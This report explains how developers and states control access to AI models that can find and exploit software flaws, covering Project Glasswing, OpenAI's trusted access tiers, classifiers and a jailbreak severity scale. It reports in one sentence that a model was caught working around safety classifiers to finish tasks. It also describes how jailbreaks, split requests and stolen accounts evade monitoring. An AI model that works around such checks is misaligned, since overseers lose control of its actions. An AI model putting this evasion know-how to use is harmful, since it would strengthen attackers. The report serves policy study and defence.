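# Controlling access to cyber-capable AI models: staged release, identity checks and export controls

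## What cyber-capable models do, and where access to them can be controlled

A cyber-capable model is an AI model that can find or exploit software flaws well enough to change what an attacker or a defender can do. The leading ones in 2026 are general-purpose language models that also do many other things well. Defenders of hospitals and banks want them for much the same reasons as attackers do, so somebody has to decide who may use them. By the end of 2026, the debate centered on four tools for controlling access: staged release by the developer, know-your-customer checks on users, government review before release, and state export controls.

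### From a flaw to a patched machine

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make the software do what its owner did not intend, such as running a stranger's commands. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so called because the maker has had zero days to fix it. An attacker who holds a zero-day can get into even an organisation that installs every update on time.

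Fixing a software flaw takes several steps, usually carried out by different people. Someone finds suspicious code and shows that the flaw is real, often by writing a small exploit called a "proof of concept". The finder tells the software's maker, who traces the cause, judges how urgent the problem is, and writes and tests a patch. Once the maker publishes the patch, everyone who runs the software has to install it. Until they do, their machines remain vulnerable, and attackers can study the patch to find the flaw. The time between the release of a patch and attacks on the flaw it fixes was already shrinking when the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024. Defenders who have not yet patched can block likely attack routes at the edge of the network and watch for signs of intrusion. A model can help with all of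 this work, but an attacker needs only the flaw and an exploit.

### One request, two purposes

*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an example. In December 2025, the makers of React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, announced a critical flaw that lets an outsider run commands on a web server. A user might ask GPT-5.5 to write a working exploit for this flaw, with instructions. A company's security team could make that request to check that the exploit fails on its own patched server, and someone planning a break-in could make it in the same words.

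By default, GPT-5.5 declined to write the exploit and offered substitutes, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. For a user whom OpenAI had vetted as a defender, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to run it on. When the next request was to try the exploit on a live web address, GPT-5.5 declined even for the vetted user. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for a smaller and more closely checked group, went ahead.

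OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5. Both models had the skill, but OpenAI knew more about the people using GPT-5.5-Cyber. That matters because nothing in a request proves who owns the server it targets. This is what dual use means in practice, and it is why so much of the argument over these models concerns identity and authorisation.

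### What models could do by late 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models in simulated company networks that it calls cyber ranges. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

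AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The NCSC helped review the security design, and nobody planted a way in. The models started on a machine that could reach the network, but they had no login for the network and had to gain administrator control of the research division's Windows systems. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models, made by OpenAI, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

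Some of the conditions favoured the attacker. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team on watch, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that guards stored credentials. A misconfigured router also let the models pass themselves off as machines inside the network, so they could skip a stage that AISI had intended them to complete. A company with a well-staffed security team would probably be harder to compromise. AISI also disabled the models' safeguards, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the results do not describe the models as the public uses them. For decisions about access, the test is useful mainly because it gives an idea of what the safeguards prevent.

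Results on real software are more mixed. Irregular, a firm that evaluates models for security risks, asked GPT-6 Astra to find zero-days in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of Easy challenges, 30% of Medium and 39% of Hard, against 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models did better on Hard than on Medium, so the labels are a rough guide. Neither solved any Elite challenges. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra found two zero-days unprompted and chained several flaws in a hardened operating system to take full control of it. Before the release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold. A model meets that threshold if, for example, it can write working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help.

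Real attackers seem to be doing simpler things. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 but found nothing new in the weaknesses attackers exploited (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributes the attacks' low cost largely to freely available hacking frameworks, which attackers combine with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers.

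### Five places to intervene

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold everything the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. A developer can keep the weights private and sell hosted access, so that the model stays on the provider's computers and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. The developer can instead publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight" and lets anyone copy, run and alter it.

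A provider that hosts a model can control access through the service by withdrawing the model, changing its safeguards overnight, or offering it in two forms. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released on 9 June 2026, share one underlying model. The public got Fable 5, with heavy safeguards, and a few defenders in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for trusted partners, got Mythos 5, with lighter ones. Three days later, a US export order barred foreign nationals from both. Anthropic could cut off access at once, but it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody.

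A provider can control access at the account level by treating users differently according to what it knows about them. OpenAI's models refuse fewer requests from defenders it has vetted, and GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI judges to be higher risk. This only works if the person using the account is the one the provider checked. Stolen logins and the resellers that the NCSC complains about both let other people in. OpenAI now requires individuals who use its most permissive models to use phishing-resistant logins.

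A provider can also judge each request on its own. Anthropic does this with safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor requests and answers and block those that look harmful. It sorts requests into benign, harmful (such as building a chain of exploits) and ambiguous (such as finding the vulnerabilities in a piece of code). On Fable 5, the classifiers block harmful and ambiguous requests, plus a wide "safety margin" of requests that are probably innocent. The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, because a small breach is likely to let through only the harmless requests at the edge. However, it also blocks some routine debugging by ordinary programmers.

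No filter of this kind blocks everything. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests that used jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still failed to refuse about one in twelve, and an attacker can try again. These figures cover only the model's own refusals, and a provider can add classifiers and account bans.

The last place to intervene is computing power, meaning the chips and data centres that a model runs on. A state can restrict who buys advanced chips, and a cloud company can refuse to rent them out.

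Publishing the weights removes all of these options except control over computing power. Monitoring, classifiers, bans and withdrawal all depend on the model running on a machine that the provider controls, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. A user with a private copy can avoid them. Refusal training remains in the published weights, but anyone who has them can often undo it with little effort. When the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a test task, AISI got past the refusal with a few repeat attempts, without having to undo the training. The developer also cannot reverse the decision to publish, because it cannot recall the copies. Theft of private weights would leave the developer in a similar position.

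Limiting access to computing power does little to stop people who only want to run such a model. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a long attack run on one of its ranges costs about $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with the closed Claude Opus models it tested. These prices are too low to deter a criminal. A shortage of chips might still limit someone who wants to run thousands of attacks at once or train a stronger model from scratch. The open-weight models in this comparison trailed the best closed ones by some months in cyber skill, so for now the other controls can still restrict access to more capable models.

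### The four tools

Under staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users first and to more as safeguards and defences improve. Know-your-customer checks, which take their name from banking, require the provider to verify a user's identity, and often their intended use, before granting access. In a government review, a state body tests the model before its public release. The review can be voluntary, as with Anthropic's promise to give US agencies early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, or a law can make release depend on the result. Export controls are legal rules that require a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreign places or people.

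| | Staged release | Know-your-customer checks | Government review | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who gets access** | Partners the developer picks | Anyone who passes the check | Usually left to the developer | Foreign users only with a licence |
| **When** | In steps, over weeks or months | On approval | After the tests, or after a set period | From the date of the rule or order |
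| **For which tasks** | Mostly defensive work, by agreement | The use that the customer declares | Any, though reviewers may ask for limits | Any, unless the licence sets conditions |
| **In which country** | Wherever the developer chooses | Any, unless the provider excludes some | Wherever the state can bind the developer | The core of the rule |
| **Who enforces it** | The developer | The provider, sometimes under a legal duty | A state agency, or the developer's own promise | The state, through penalties on the company |

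Staged release, identity checks and export controls overlap in practice. OpenAI's trusted access combines identity checks with staged release, and for a while in June 2026 Mythos 5 was subject to both a staged release and an export order. With open-weight models, identity checks can't control access once the files are public, but a review or delay before publication can still have an effect.

### Who might misuse them

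Opportunistic criminals have modest skills and little money, and they target whoever is easy to rob. The NCSC's 2024 assessment groups them with hacktivists and the less skilled hackers-for-hire. It predicted that AI would not help this group move through a network after the first break-in, but Zero Energy has made that prediction out of date. Lawfare describes a lone hacker who used two hosted models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. Researchers know this from a copy they obtained of the hacker's working files.

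Organised crime groups have skilled members and money to spend, though their budgets are limited. They also sell tools to others, and the NCSC thought it almost certain that capable groups would market AI-enabled ones to anyone willing to pay. If so, a control that prevents novices from using a model may not stop them from buying tools that a gang has built with it.

State services (intelligence agencies, military units and the hackers who work for them) have the most expertise and resources, and they are persistent. Over the year to June 2026, the NCSC traced three-quarters of the attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure to hostile states, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. The tools used in an attack don't always show whether state services or criminals were behind it. The FBI has warned that both use Artex, one of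 the hacking frameworks the NCSC is tracking.

The NCSC's scheme, which sorts outside attackers by skill and resources, does not cover insiders at approved organisations. These are employees or contractors of a trusted partner who misuse their access, perhaps by selling a zero-day instead of reporting it. Vetting the organisation does little to stop them, and a phishing-resistant login does nothing, because their login is genuine. The provider has to check which systems the user is targeting and whether the systems' owners have agreed.

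## The case for staged release by the developer

Supporters of staged release argue that the developer is best placed to control a dangerous model because it knows the model best from testing it first and usually controls the service through which people use it. Once customers are using the model, the developer can watch for misuse, tighten a safeguard within hours and withdraw access if the safeguard fails. A ministry would probably hear of a problem later and then have to ask the company to fix it.

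Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which has released cyber-capable models in stages since April 2026 and published a lot about the process. Anthropic has a stake in the conclusion, so outside tests deserve extra weight where they exist.

### From GPT-2 to structured access

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so it published only the smallest of four versions. It published larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, after reporting no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two computer scientists from Brown University had published a replica of the full model. OpenAI also could not take back any version it had released, because it had published the weights.

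Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, described an alternative in *Structured access* (2022). The developer keeps the model and lets people use it through an interface that limits what they can do with it and how much they can learn about its workings. OpenAI had done this with GPT-3 in 2020. Hosting the model also lets the developer reverse a stage of the release. Anthropic's releases combine the gradually widening release used for GPT-2 with the hosted access Shevlane described.

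### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave the model to the members of Project Glasswing for defensive work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

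Anthropic expected partners to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source code, and to run penetration tests (mock attacks authorized by the system's owner). It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) and $125 per million output tokens. Partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days.

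By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic had added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Many came from industries the first group had hardly covered, such as power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were among those with access.

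Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains its choice of partners by the damage that an attack could do. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Choosing partners this way makes sense if the aim is to protect many people while few have access to the model. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, the fix helps everyone who installs it, including people who will never have access to the model.

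### One model in two forms

Anthropic wanted to sell models of this strength to everyone eventually, but it first needed safeguards to block dangerous uses. In April it planned to try new safeguards on a weaker Opus model, where a failure would matter less. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had safeguards that blocked cyber requests, which Opus 4.6 lacked. On 9 June, the company released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners.

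On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards good enough for a general release. A week later, it described its safeguards as robust enough. Test results may have arrived in between, but Anthropic did not explain in either announcement what had changed, so customers and governments had to take its judgement largely on trust.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes the models' cyber safeguards. A probe, which is a small detector, screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the numbers that pass through the model as it works). If the probe flags a conversation, it goes to a classifier, and the two results together determine whether to block the exchange. On most interfaces, the older Opus 4.8 then answers instead, and the user sees a notice. The probe can't be run on the text of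 a conversation alone, so the developer has a tool that a regulator who sees only the text would lack.

Opus 4.8, the fallback model, is much less skilled at writing exploits. In one test, Anthropic gave its models crashes from an old version of Firefox and asked them to turn these into working exploits, with some of the browser's defences removed. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Opus 4.8 is still useful to an attacker, though. CyberScoop calls its dual-use cyber abilities impressive, if not unique.

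The safeguards do not always act immediately. On ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but took an average of 27 turns to do so. The model had presumably done some of the work by then, although Anthropic says the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on its cyber tests. These tests did not include attempts to evade the safeguards.

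### What the classifiers block

After the US government lifted the export order that had suspended both models, Anthropic published a more detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers should stop. It sorts cyber work into four categories:

- **Prohibited use** covers work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as making ransomware or sabotaging a water supply. The classifiers should block all of it.
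- **High-risk dual use** covers much of a professional tester's ordinary work, including penetration testing and writing exploits. Anthropic blocks it on Fable 5 "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors".
- **Low-risk dual use** includes finding flaws that other available tools can already find. Anthropic allows many of these requests but blocks a large fraction.
- **Benign use** includes debugging, installing patches and studying logs after a break-in. The classifiers should allow it, and Anthropic counts a block here as a mistake.

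Much of the safety margin falls in the low-risk category, and for Fable 5 Anthropic made the margin wider than for any earlier model.

The classifiers check one conversation at a time, but an attacker can split a job into many requests that each look innocent. Partly for this reason, Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models (Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later models at least as capable) for 30 days, even when customers reach them through another company's cloud. Staff can then look for patterns across requests and study new jailbreaks. Anthropic promises not to train models on this data and to log every time a person looks at it. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that the rule overrode earlier contracts in which Anthropic had agreed to keep no data.

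### The cost in blocked requests

At launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model as well as cyber requests, and it includes requests that Anthropic was right to block. As The Hacker News (2026) points out, it is therefore an upper limit on the disruption and does not measure how often the safeguards make mistakes.

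An average across all users also hides how unevenly the fallback affects them. A security researcher may see it all day, while someone who uses Fable 5 to plan budgets may never see it. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force team, as saying that the model rejects "any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. These are individual complaints, but Anthropic also called the safeguards stricter than ideal.

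The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the public was never going to get Mythos, so the alternative to Fable 5 was Opus 4.8 all the time. A user who falls back to Opus in one session out of twenty is still better off than before. This argument holds for most customers, but it is weaker for a defender outside Glasswing, who needs the skills that the safeguards remove.

Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with an added classifier that blocked a newly reported bypass in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company gave no figure for the increase. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Fable 5.1 also let every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, which the company had treated as ambiguous and blocked in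 June.

### Wider access by November

Anthropic widened access for defenders too. In August it offered Mythos 5's cyber skills through the products of security companies and set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). On 6 October it replaced the invitation-only arrangement with three tiers that people can apply for, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

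| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Default limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defense Access** | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | None for organisations |
| **Red Team Access** | Organisations | Authorised mock attacks, writing exploits | 75 |
| **Specialized Access** | Organisations | Authorised mock attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 |

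All three tiers include Mythos models. An independent researcher can therefore use a passport and a selfie to apply for a kind of model that only about 50 organisations had in April, although its use is more restricted than in the higher tiers. Applicants for Red Team Access must show much more, such as a professional accreditation or a record of past tests, and must confirm that they run background checks. Anthropic and the US government review applications for the top tier together. Anthropic bans some uses in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

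The November models kept the same pairing. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that only vetted users can access Mythos 5.2, the less restricted form. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that most cyber requests flagged on Fable 5.2, the public form, still go to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic has since released several stronger Opus models. Both 5.2 models cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

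Anthropic has loosened its retention rule. It is building a system that would run its automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is ready, eligible customers that already have an exemption can use the 5.2 models without Anthropic keeping their data. This helps banks and other customers with strict confidentiality duties, but it leaves Anthropic with less data to search if a customer's employee misuses the model.

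### Grading a jailbreak

Staged release depends on noticing when a safeguard has failed and judging how serious the failure is. In June 2026, companies and governments had no agreed way to tell a trivial jailbreak from a dangerous one. Anthropic and its Glasswing partners have since drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

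Assessors set the level by scoring four criteria separately and adding the scores. But if a jailbreak gives the attacker nothing beyond what existing tools offer, they stop scoring and rate it CJS-0.

Suppose someone posts a prompt on a public forum that gets a hypothetical model, Model X, to carry out expert-level cyberattacks of almost every kind. The prompt works on the first try, even for people who know little about AI. No other available tool can carry out such attacks. A year later, several free models can, and the prompt still works on Model X.

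| Criterion | What raises the score | First week | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain** | The attacker gets further beyond existing tools | 4, the highest score | 0 |
| **Breadth** | The jailbreak works for more targets and types of attack | Highest score | Not needed |
| **Ease of weaponisation** | Turning the jailbreak into an attack takes less effort and less skill with AI | Highest score | Not needed |
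| **Discoverability** | Attackers can get hold of the jailbreak more easily | Highest score | Not needed |
| **Level** | | **CJS-4** | **CJS-0** |

The first result matches one of Anthropic's examples. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safeguards across many offensive tasks. Anthropic rates this prompt CJS-4. Assessors can raise the calculated level, for instance if the developer has no quick fix, but they cannot lower it.

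An attacker could do just as much damage with Model X in the second year, but the score falls because fixing Model X would no longer prevent that damage. This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but it means that if one company carelessly releases a strong model, jailbreaks of everyone else's models are rated less severe. People could also dispute which tools count as widely available, and a developer under pressure would have a reason to include more of them.

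### Commercial interest and the choice of partners

Anthropic makes money when people use its models, and TechCentral.ie notes that the company released Fable 5 while preparing for a possible stock market listing. This gives Anthropic a reason to find its safeguards adequate. Safeguards can also protect its market. Fable 5's classifiers screen for attempts to train a rival model on its answers and for work on building frontier language models. Anthropic says it worries that other developers would build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. That worry may well be sincere, but Anthropic's terms of service already forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models.

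Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale for two months, presumably giving up revenue. Its written rules did not clearly require it to be so careful with Fable 5. Those rules sort cyber risk into two tiers, and Anthropic added the new blocks even though it had placed the underlying model in the lower tier. This is some evidence of good faith, but it also means that much of the protection depends on a choice the company could reverse.

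Another problem is that the developer chooses the partners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners in Glasswing, and they also sell access to Claude through their clouds. They run software that billions of people rely on, so anyone choosing partners would probably include them. But Anthropic made the choice, and a hospital or small software company that it left out had nobody else to appeal to. In June, when Glasswing had about 200 members, the company thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

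The October tiers are an improvement, since applicants can now read the criteria and get a decision on basic access in about two days. Rejected applicants can try again after a week. But the same company still decides, and it keeps "sole discretion" to withdraw access if it sees a breach of its policies. The US government's role in the top tier adds some outside scrutiny, though a power company abroad may not welcome a review by US officials. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects of this kind. Such a body could also hear appeals, which would answer much of this objection.

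### Safeguards that can fail

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic expected its safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though it does not claim they are perfect. AISI made partial progress against the safeguards within its first few days of testing, but had not reliably got the model to complete long attack tasks by the release. AISI described these findings as interim.

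Anthropic's own results are encouraging, but the tests had limits. It reported that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks most or all cyber tasks. Most of those hours went into a public contest against Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not against Fable 5. The private contest on Fable 5 drew about 2,000 attempts, none successful. Participants could not fully automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which a real attacker might do. Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind, and it completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7.

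The company replies that a safeguard only has to make jailbreaks slow and difficult enough for staff to catch them before anyone uses them at scale. This is a reasonable standard for stopping criminals, who need to attack many victims with little effort on each. It is less reassuring against a state service, which may need to succeed only once and can spend weeks on the attempt.

The episode in June also qualifies the claim that the developer knows its model best, since outsiders may be the first to see that a repair is needed. Researchers at Amazon, a partner and investor, found the bypass that led to the suspension. Developers can switch a model off within hours, but repairs may take longer. Anthropic shut off both models quickly but took more than two weeks to return Fable 5 to the public with a better classifier.

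Attackers can also avoid the safeguards by using someone else's account. Illegal resellers already offer such access, and Anthropic has found large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities through its own service. Each new partner adds employees whose logins are worth stealing. Anthropic limits the number of users in the higher tiers and requires them to use phishing-resistant logins, a requirement it will extend to Defense Access on 15 December. These measures make theft harder but do little about insiders.

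### Rivals, and models that stay inside

A developer can only stage the release of its own models. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies might release them without safeguards. The replica of GPT-2 appeared about six months after OpenAI first announced the model. Supporters of staged release think even a few months' delay is worthwhile if defenders use it to fix the most important software. Anthropic also wants the government to make Anthropic's voluntary practices mandatory for all frontier developers, which implies that one company's restraint is not enough.

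Anthropic's public models are also catching up with its restricted ones. In its tests, Opus 5.5 with the safeguards off scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, while Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. Anthropic sells Opus 5.5 to the public, but weeks earlier it had restricted Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. The public version of Opus 5.5 has safeguards, so the policy hasn't simply failed. But it increasingly relies on classifiers that are known to be imperfect, rather than on keeping strong models away from the public.

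A developer could instead keep its strongest models for its own staff, which would extend the first stage of a staged release indefinitely. That would keep the models away from outside criminals, unless somebody stole the weights. But defenders would lose access too, and outsiders would have fewer chances to find problems the company had missed. Restricting models to staff would also not remove the risks from their own behaviour. During internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers to finish a task.

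## The case for wide access with identity checks

A developer that gives its strongest model to a few dozen firms leaves most defenders without it. It could instead let anyone apply, check who they are and what they want the model for, and admit everyone who passes. Supporters argue that a model's risk depends on who uses it and for what, as well as on how capable it is. A provider that knows something about its users can help a security team and refuse a criminal who sends the same request.

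OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues for wide access with identity checks in the company's own programme. OpenAI does not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants to use objective criteria, such as identity verification, and to automate the checks over time so that small organisations can get access as well as large ones. OpenAI published this a week after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* quotes Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, as saying that no one "should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

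OpenAI predicted in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that many cyber-capable models would soon be widely available, some with open weights. Supporters also argue that, if this is right, refusing access only delays attackers and deprives defenders of time they could spend fixing flaws.

### From bank accounts to cloud servers

Know-your-customer rules grew out of the fight against money laundering. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records and report large cash transactions. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress also made them verify the identity of anyone who opens an account. Later rules made banks find out who owns the companies they serve and what each customer is likely to use the account for. The bank can then compare the expected use with the actual transactions. If a small flower shop starts to receive large transfers from abroad,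 the bank has to look into it and may have to report it to the authorities.

But checks have also led some banks to close the accounts of whole groups of customers, such as charities that work in war zones and firms that send money to poor countries. They did so because checks cost money and a bank that lets a launderer in risks a large fine. Regulators call these closures "de-risking".

The US government then tried to extend the idea to cloud computing. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules that would make cloud companies verify their foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a duty to report foreign customers who train powerful AI models. The department proposed a rule covering both in January 2024, but had not finalized it when Trump revoked Biden's order a year later.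 In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), the policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed similar checks on customers who rent enough computing power to train a leading model.

Those proposals on AI training concern a few very large purchases. Checks on people who use a finished model have to cover far more customers, and the amount a customer spends is a poor indicator of an attack, since a long attack run can cost less than a restaurant meal.

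In 2025, Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, applied the idea to cyber defence in *Asymmetry by Design*. Under what they called "differential access", developers should shape who gets a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. They described three increasingly strict approaches. Under "Promote Access", the developer spreads a low-risk capability widely. Under "Manage Access", it gives different users different levels of access. Under "Deny by Default", it refuses almost everyone, though Ee and colleagues still wanted some defenders to have access so that they could prepare before attackers got something similar. Glasswing in April 2026 was close to Deny by Default, while OpenAI's programme is a form of Manage Access.

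### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cyber skill, the level below "Critical". The company acknowledged that restrictions meant to prevent harm had got in the way of honest security work. The pilot let individuals reduce those restrictions by verifying their identity, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group.

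In April, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme, with the aim of admitting thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added more tiers and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests and has extra skills, including binary reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Defenders need this to study malware because its source code is rarely available.

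GPT-5.4-Cyber itself went to a smaller group of vetted security companies, other organisations and researchers. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 companies that had joined the wider effort, including Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Cloudflare. Five of the 17 were also launch partners in Glasswing: Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Large firms were therefore in a good position to get access under both companies' schemes, although OpenAI's also had a route for individuals.

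Applicants may have to describe their organisation, their security work and the account they plan to use. In June, OpenAI listed the factors it weighs, including identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Assessing the last factor requires much judgement, so the criteria were less objective than the company had hoped in April. Paying for a contract did not guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, the successor to GPT-5.4-Cyber.

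In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, both open to approved individuals as well as organisations. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the models answered a set of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or getting around a login:

| Access | Model | Intended work | Advanced requests answered |
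|---|---|---|---|
| **Public** | GPT-5.6 Sol, with outer safeguards | General use | 1.5% |
| **Daybreak Blue** | GPT-5.6 Sol, without outer safeguards | Code review, malware analysis, incident response | 2.0% |
| **Daybreak Red** | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorised attacks, testing exploits | 57.3% |
| **Daybreak Red** | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Authorised attacks, testing exploits, finding zero-days | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes the systems that screen requests, but the model's training still makes it refuse, so passing the checks for Blue made almost no difference for these advanced requests. The test did not cover routine defensive work, where Blue probably helps much more.

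One of OpenAI's examples is a request for a Mac program that reads a browser's stored login cookies without triggering the system's permission prompt. A company's red team (staff who attack its systems with permission) might use such a program to show what malware could steal from an employee's laptop, but a thief could use it too. GPT-5.6 Sol refused the request at both the public and Blue levels, as did GPT-5.5-Cyber. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber gave a method. An approved Red user could therefore get a refusal from one model and an answer from the next, even if nobody had learned anything new about the user, so how OpenAI trains each model matters as much as how it checks people.

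The more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, is not always better for defenders. It scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports. OpenAI recommends Blue as the starting point for most defenders.

OpenAI became more selective again in November with GPT-6 Cyber, its most powerful cyber model, which it rates Critical. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that researchers used it to find 81 serious new flaws in the Firefox browser. They also used it to write exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that many servers run. Although OpenAI objects to picking winners, it gave the model to a select group of Red customers first and promised it to the rest of that tier within weeks.

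### Anthropic and Google

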